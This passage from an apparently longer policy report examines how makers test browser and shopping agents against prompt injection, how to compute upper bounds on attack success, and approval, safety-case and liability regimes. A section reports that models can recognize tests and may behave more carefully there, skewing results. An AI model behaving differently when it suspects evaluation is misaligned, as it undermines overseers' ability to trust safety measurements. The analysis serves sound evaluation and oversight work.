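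The Opus 5 browser result has the same problem. Its upper bound is 2.3% if each of the 129 environments counts as one trial, and 0.23% if each of the 1,290 attempts does. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per environment and ρ measures how similar the results are within an environment. Opus 4.8's results without protections suggest that ρ was roughly 0.5. The 1,290 attempts would then be equivalent to about 235 independent ones, and the upper bound would be around 1.3%.

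These bounds apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Workado's text detector failed when customers used it on everyday writing, which was unlike the text it had been tested on. Attackers also have a reason to look for methods that a test left out.

### Agents that recognize a test

The calculations also assume that the agent behaves the same way in a test as in real use. OpenAI replayed tasks from its employees' coding work with different models and searched the models' written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. It found such signs in 8.83% of Astra's runs and 2.56% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 0.75% in the original work.

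A model may be aware that it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. Anthropic found traces of test awareness in Opus 4.8's internal activity, and the model consistently rated transcripts of real work as more realistic than test transcripts. When researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it less aware of being tested, its behavior changed only moderately.

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Sol had 36% fewer serious misbehavior flags than GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks, and about 37% fewer after excluding runs in which a model had visibly suspected a test. This suggests that suspicion of testing doesn't explain the improvement on those tasks, but it doesn't show whether suspicion affects prompt injection results. An agent that suspects a test may be more careful about instructions on a web page, which would make the published attack success rate too low. A maker could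 check by planting harmless instructions on ordinary websites, such as a request to click an irrelevant button, and comparing how often consenting users' agents follow them there with how often agents follow them in tests.

### What a published rate should state

Most makers publish no safety results that others can check. Of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, 25 had no published internal safety results, and 23 had no information about outside testing at the end of 2025, according to the index's *Further Details*. Makers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

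The index covers only public information, so some of the other companies may have run good tests and kept the results private. Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The 2026 cards from Anthropic and OpenAI are much more informative than most of what the index found. Even so, Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result published with the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials.

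For a published attack success rate to be credible, the maker should state:

- the product and model version, the date, and which safeguards were on, including whether users get them by default
- where the agent was working and which accounts it could reach
- who created the attacks, which model they created them against, and whether they could adapt them to this one
- what counted as a success
- the numbers of successes and trials, by attempt and by environment, with a 95% upper bound
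- how the same attacks did against an agent known to be vulnerable
- any successful attacks that the maker knows about from outside the test

Companies already have most of this information when they finish a test, so publishing it would take little extra work. For Opus 5, the result might read: "In July 2026, with auto mode on, no attack succeeded in 129 web environments, each tried ten times. Testers created the attacks for an older model, and up to 2.3% of similar environments could still be vulnerable." Anthropic's evidence supports that statement but not a claim that the agent is immune to prompt injection.

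## Proposals for approval before sale, safety cases and liability

Makers of browser agents mostly decide for themselves what to test and what to publish. Reformers have proposed three main ways to change this. A government agency could approve AI products before sale, companies could be required to write safety cases, or courts could make companies pay when their products cause harm. European Union laws already use parts of all three.

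### An FDA for AI

Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, proposed a federal agency that would keep certain complex and dangerous algorithms off the market until their makers showed that they were safe and effective for their intended use. He expected lawsuits and damaged reputations, which eventually correct most products, to work too slowly for algorithms that harm people gradually or make disastrous errors only rarely. His main evidence is the FDA's history. In 1937 an American company dissolved a medicine in a poisonous liquid and sold the mixture without testing it. More than 100 people died, many of them children, and Congress introduced review before sale the next year. Tutt wanted an agency for algorithms to be set up before a similar disaster happened.

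*Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, recommends that regulators approve each foundation model before sale and then separately approve its use in high-risk products. Foundation models are general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Developers would have to prove safety, and outside auditors would check the evidence.

The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group, thinks the FDA's approach fits finished applications best and may be unworkable for foundation models. That seems right for consumer agents, because approving a model would not show that a shopping agent built on it was safe. Reviewing the model could still catch faults that every product built on it would inherit.

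Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a veto. The veto makes companies test more carefully, partly because the same agency will judge their next product. Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that made this work for drugs and doubt that the most advanced AI models meet them yet. Their main concern is catastrophic risk from general-purpose models. Consumer products meet some of the conditions better:

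| Condition | Drugs | Home robots | Browser agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product is easy to define | A fixed molecule | Fixed hardware, changing software | Model, tools and safeguards all change |
| The makers are easy to identify | Yes | Yes, while there are few | Large developers are, small companies building on their models less so |
| Testers know how to measure the harm | Often, as with liver damage | For force, falls and fire, but less for bad decisions | Results depend heavily on the attacker |
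| The regulator can see the testing | Yes | Only if the maker shares it | Only if the maker shares it |

An agency could meet the last condition by requiring companies to register tests before running them. That would also stop a company from running ten tests and publishing only the best one. The first condition is harder to meet because an approval for a browser agent could be out of date within weeks unless it also covered a list of future changes, as UpDoc's clearance did.

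Even a regulator that can block sales can have trouble getting evidence after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run follow-up studies. This is a reason for caution about the FDA's suggestion that it might accept more uncertainty about AI devices before sale in return for monitoring afterward.

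### Objections to approval

The economist Sam Peltzman made the classic argument that requiring approval does harm by delaying good products. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), he found that the number of new drugs reaching Americans fell from more than 40 a year to about 16 after a 1962 law required proof that drugs worked. He calculated that patients lost more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. But some of the missing drugs were probably useless, since a government review found that about 1,050 of some 3,440 products approved before the law were ineffective.

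Delaying AI products can cause harm too. According to Waymo, its cars had 55 fewer serious-injury crashes over 271.3 million miles than human drivers would have had. At the spring 2026 pace of about 200 million miles a year, taking the cars off the road for a year would mean about 40 more such crashes. Taking shopping agents off the market for a year would mostly inconvenience people. The case for a quick decision therefore depends on what people would use in the meantime.

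Carpenter and Ezell also point out that most of the cost of approval comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision. Having to submit the results would add much less cost for a company that needs those experiments anyway to support its advertising.

A second objection is that general-purpose products have no single intended use. The FDA approves a drug for a particular condition, but people ask the same chatbot for recipes, legal advice and help with depression. *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) describes one answer, from Australia's medical regulator, which treats general-purpose AI used for a medical purpose as a possible medical device. Developers must either prevent people from seeking health support through their products or show that the products are safe for it. Even the first option requires evidence, because a developer would have to measure how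 often its chatbot still gave medical advice and what it told someone in a crisis.

*Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) argues that AI isn't a device. Kim says the FDA's decision to regulate software as a device is like classifying methods of peeling potatoes as kitchen appliances. By his count, 96% of more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices reached the market through substantial equivalence, which he considers incompatible with machine learning. He suggests that the FDA could regulate medical AI as a drug or set up a new center for it.

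Kim is right that the evidence is weak, but the regulatory category matters less than he suggests. DePuy's hip was clearly a device, and comparison with older products still did not reveal its fault. Treating AI as a drug would help mainly because new drugs need trials. AI Now warns that an approval agency could end up offering "check-box certification", as a new agency would if it accepted comparisons with untested products.

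### A safety case for a shopping agent

A safety case consists of a claim, an argument for it, and evidence for each step of the argument. Suppose a company claims that fewer than one in 10,000 of its shopping agent's purchases is a wrong payment of more than €50. It argues that the payment software blocks anything over €50 until the user approves it, so for such a payment to go through, the agent must propose a wrong purchase and the user must also fail to notice.

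| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The software blocks every payment over €50 that the user hasn't approved | Code review, and attempts to get around the block while attackers control the agent |
| The agent proposes a wrong purchase less than once in 1,000 times | 3,000 varied test purchases over €50 without a wrong proposal |
| Users approve fewer than 10% of wrong proposals | A study in which consenting users approved 20 of 300 planted errors |

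Multiplying the last two rates gives 1/1,000 × 1/10, or one in 10,000. Each has a 95% upper bound, so the company can be at least 90% confident that both bounds hold. Testing the claim directly would take about 30,000 purchases without a wrong payment.

The multiplication is valid only if users notice wrong purchases equally well whatever caused them. An attacker who hijacks the agent will try to make the wrong order look right, perhaps by copying the name and picture of the product the user wanted. The company should therefore repeat the user study with orders designed by attackers. If users approved half of those orders, the safety case would hold for ordinary mistakes but not for prompt injection.

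Makers of self-driving cars already have a standard for safety cases, UL 4600, which the standards organization UL first published in 2020. The maker must argue that the vehicle is safe, address a long list of hazards or explain why they don't apply, and monitor after launch whether its assumptions hold. The standard doesn't set a pass mark or a required number of test miles. This flexibility suits new products, but it also means two companies can meet the standard with very different levels of risk.

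OpenAI adopted safety cases in 2026. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model needs a review before it moves from research to staff use and again before release. These reviews could prevent a dangerous launch, but OpenAI set the rule for itself and can change it.

### Who checks the argument

A company writing its own safety case may start from the conclusion that its product is safe. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. BAE Systems had written the Nimrod's safety case, and another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the case had missed the key dangers because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was "safe anyway". BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards unresolved.

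Independent review is adequate only if people expect the reviewer to find problems. UL 4600 requires independent assessment but lets the maker employ the assessor, provided the assessor is sufficiently separate from the design team. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes that regulators examine critical evidence themselves and pay outside evaluators from mandatory industry fees, so that companies don't choose their own evaluators. A reviewer of a shopping agent should also be able to run new attacks, because the company's results cover only the attacks it tried.

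Williams and colleagues want health regulators to require a particular kind of safety case. They distinguish three arguments: that a system can't cause harm, that outside controls prevent it from causing harm, and that people can trust it not to cause harm even where it could. The shopping agent's case relies on outside controls. Williams and colleagues argue that controls won't work for therapy chatbots, because a filter that blocks dangerous messages can't detect dependence that builds up over months of harmless-looking ones.

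They propose that developers show "alignment plausibility" instead. The idea comes from biological plausibility, the practice of explaining why a treatment should work. A developer would explain which clinical values its product follows, how training instills them, and how monitoring would detect drift. The proposal includes an example for a fictional product, TheraGPT, that breaks these claims into smaller ones, each with its own evidence.

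In medicine, too, a plausible explanation doesn't guarantee that a treatment works. There were good reasons to expect renal denervation to lower blood pressure, but Medtronic's first catheter did not clearly outperform a sham procedure. Williams and colleagues ask for evidence from before and after launch, but they would leave the choice of measures largely to developers. Developers could then choose measures that favor their products, much as POM chose favorable studies for its juice advertisements. A regulator could avoid this by setting a few measures for every therapy chatbot, such as how often it misses a simulated suicidal user, and letting developers add others.

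### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its main product safety duties apply only to high-risk systems, and few consumer agents qualify. A system can be high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU law already requires an outside body to assess. It can also qualify if its use is on a list that includes employment, education and credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes.

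| Product | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Shopping or browser agent | Not high-risk unless the maker intends it for a listed use |
| Insulin-dosing app | High-risk, as a medical device that needs outside assessment |
| Therapy chatbot | High-risk if it is such a device, or if it infers emotions from a user's face or voice |
| Home robot | Mostly under the separate Machinery Regulation |

Whether a product counts as high-risk depends largely on its maker's stated purpose. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the European Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 define that purpose by the instructions, technical documents and promotional material. An advertisement can therefore make a product high-risk. Another firm, Arthur Cox, notes that human supervision doesn't change a system's status. The guidelines aren't binding, as the law firm PLMJ points out, but regulators will probably follow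 them.

For most listed uses, makers assess their own systems. They must manage risks, check the quality of their training and test data, document how the system meets the rules, design it for human oversight, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. The resulting documentation resembles a safety case, but no outsider has to read it before launch. The Act also sets no maximum rate of harm, so a maker can document its testing thoroughly and still choose a lenient target.

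In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. They will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The EU's reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. This is a real problem because companies can't easily show that they comply with unfinished standards.

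The exemption for older products is harder to defend. If a company sells one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This rewards companies for launching early and discourages them from making major safety improvements. It would also accept a product's presence on the market in place of evidence, as happened with the predicates used for hip implants.

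The amendment also says that AI used solely for convenience or automation is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A robot's chore-planning software should count as a safety component, even though it seems to be for convenience, because its failure could leave a hot pan within a child's reach. The Machinery Regulation takes effect in January 2027, but the Commission has until August 2028 to add requirements for high-risk AI to it. A company could therefore sell home robots for about 18 months under the regulation before the AI requirements apply.

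Some of the changes are stricter. The law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), explains that the Commission's AI Office will supervise products that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and will have the power to inspect those companies. Such products would include OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. The amendment also allows fines for model suppliers that fail to agree in writing to give makers of high-risk products the information they need. The FDA's proposed file on models, by contrast, would be voluntary.

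### Making companies pay

The EU's *Product Liability Directive* (2024) will affect many more consumer agents, because it doesn't depend on risk categories. It covers software, including AI that runs on a company's servers, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. A company can be liable for a defect it introduced in an update.

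Proving a defect in an AI product would be hard without the maker's records. If an insulin app gives a patient too high a dose, for example, the company holds the logs of what the agent heard. Under the directive, a patient who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the patient has shown that it is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

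Courts must also presume a defect if a product didn't meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm that occurred. The delay to the AI Act weakens this provision because the Act's duties for high-risk systems won't apply until 2027 or 2028, so an injured person can't rely on a breach of them before then.

The directive covers injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial loss. If a hijacked browser agent emptied someone's bank account, the victim would have to rely on other laws. The directive may therefore exclude the most common serious harm from shopping agents.

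The risk of damages will prompt testing only if companies take it seriously before launch. Suppose the two-year hip trial described earlier, with about 1,200 patients, had cost $50,000 per patient, or $60 million. Johnson & Johnson later offered a settlement estimated at $2.47 billion. On those figures, the trial would have been worth paying for if DePuy had seen even a 2.4% chance of such a failure and expected the trial to reveal it. DePuy sold the total-hip version without such a trial, and the settlement came ten years after the European launch, when the executives who made the decision might have moved on. But one case can't show how often liability prompts proper testing, because a company that tests properly and drops a bad product rarely makes the news.

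Companies might also avoid tests whose results a court could later order them to disclose. The directive reduces this temptation because a maker can't escape liability just by showing that it didn't look for a defect. It can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

The threat of large damages does less to deter a start-up that would go bankrupt after a few serious injuries. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer that has to pay the claims has reason to examine the evidence before launch and charge more for a risky product. UL began in the 1890s with support from fire insurers that wanted someone to test electrical equipment.

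Insurers need enough claims data to set accurate prices. Swiss Re could compare Waymo's claims over 25 million miles with those of human drivers, but no insurer has comparable records for home robots. An insurer would have to ask makers for force measurements and dummy tests, or charge more to cover the unknown risk. A high premium would at least give a careful maker a reason to share its results.
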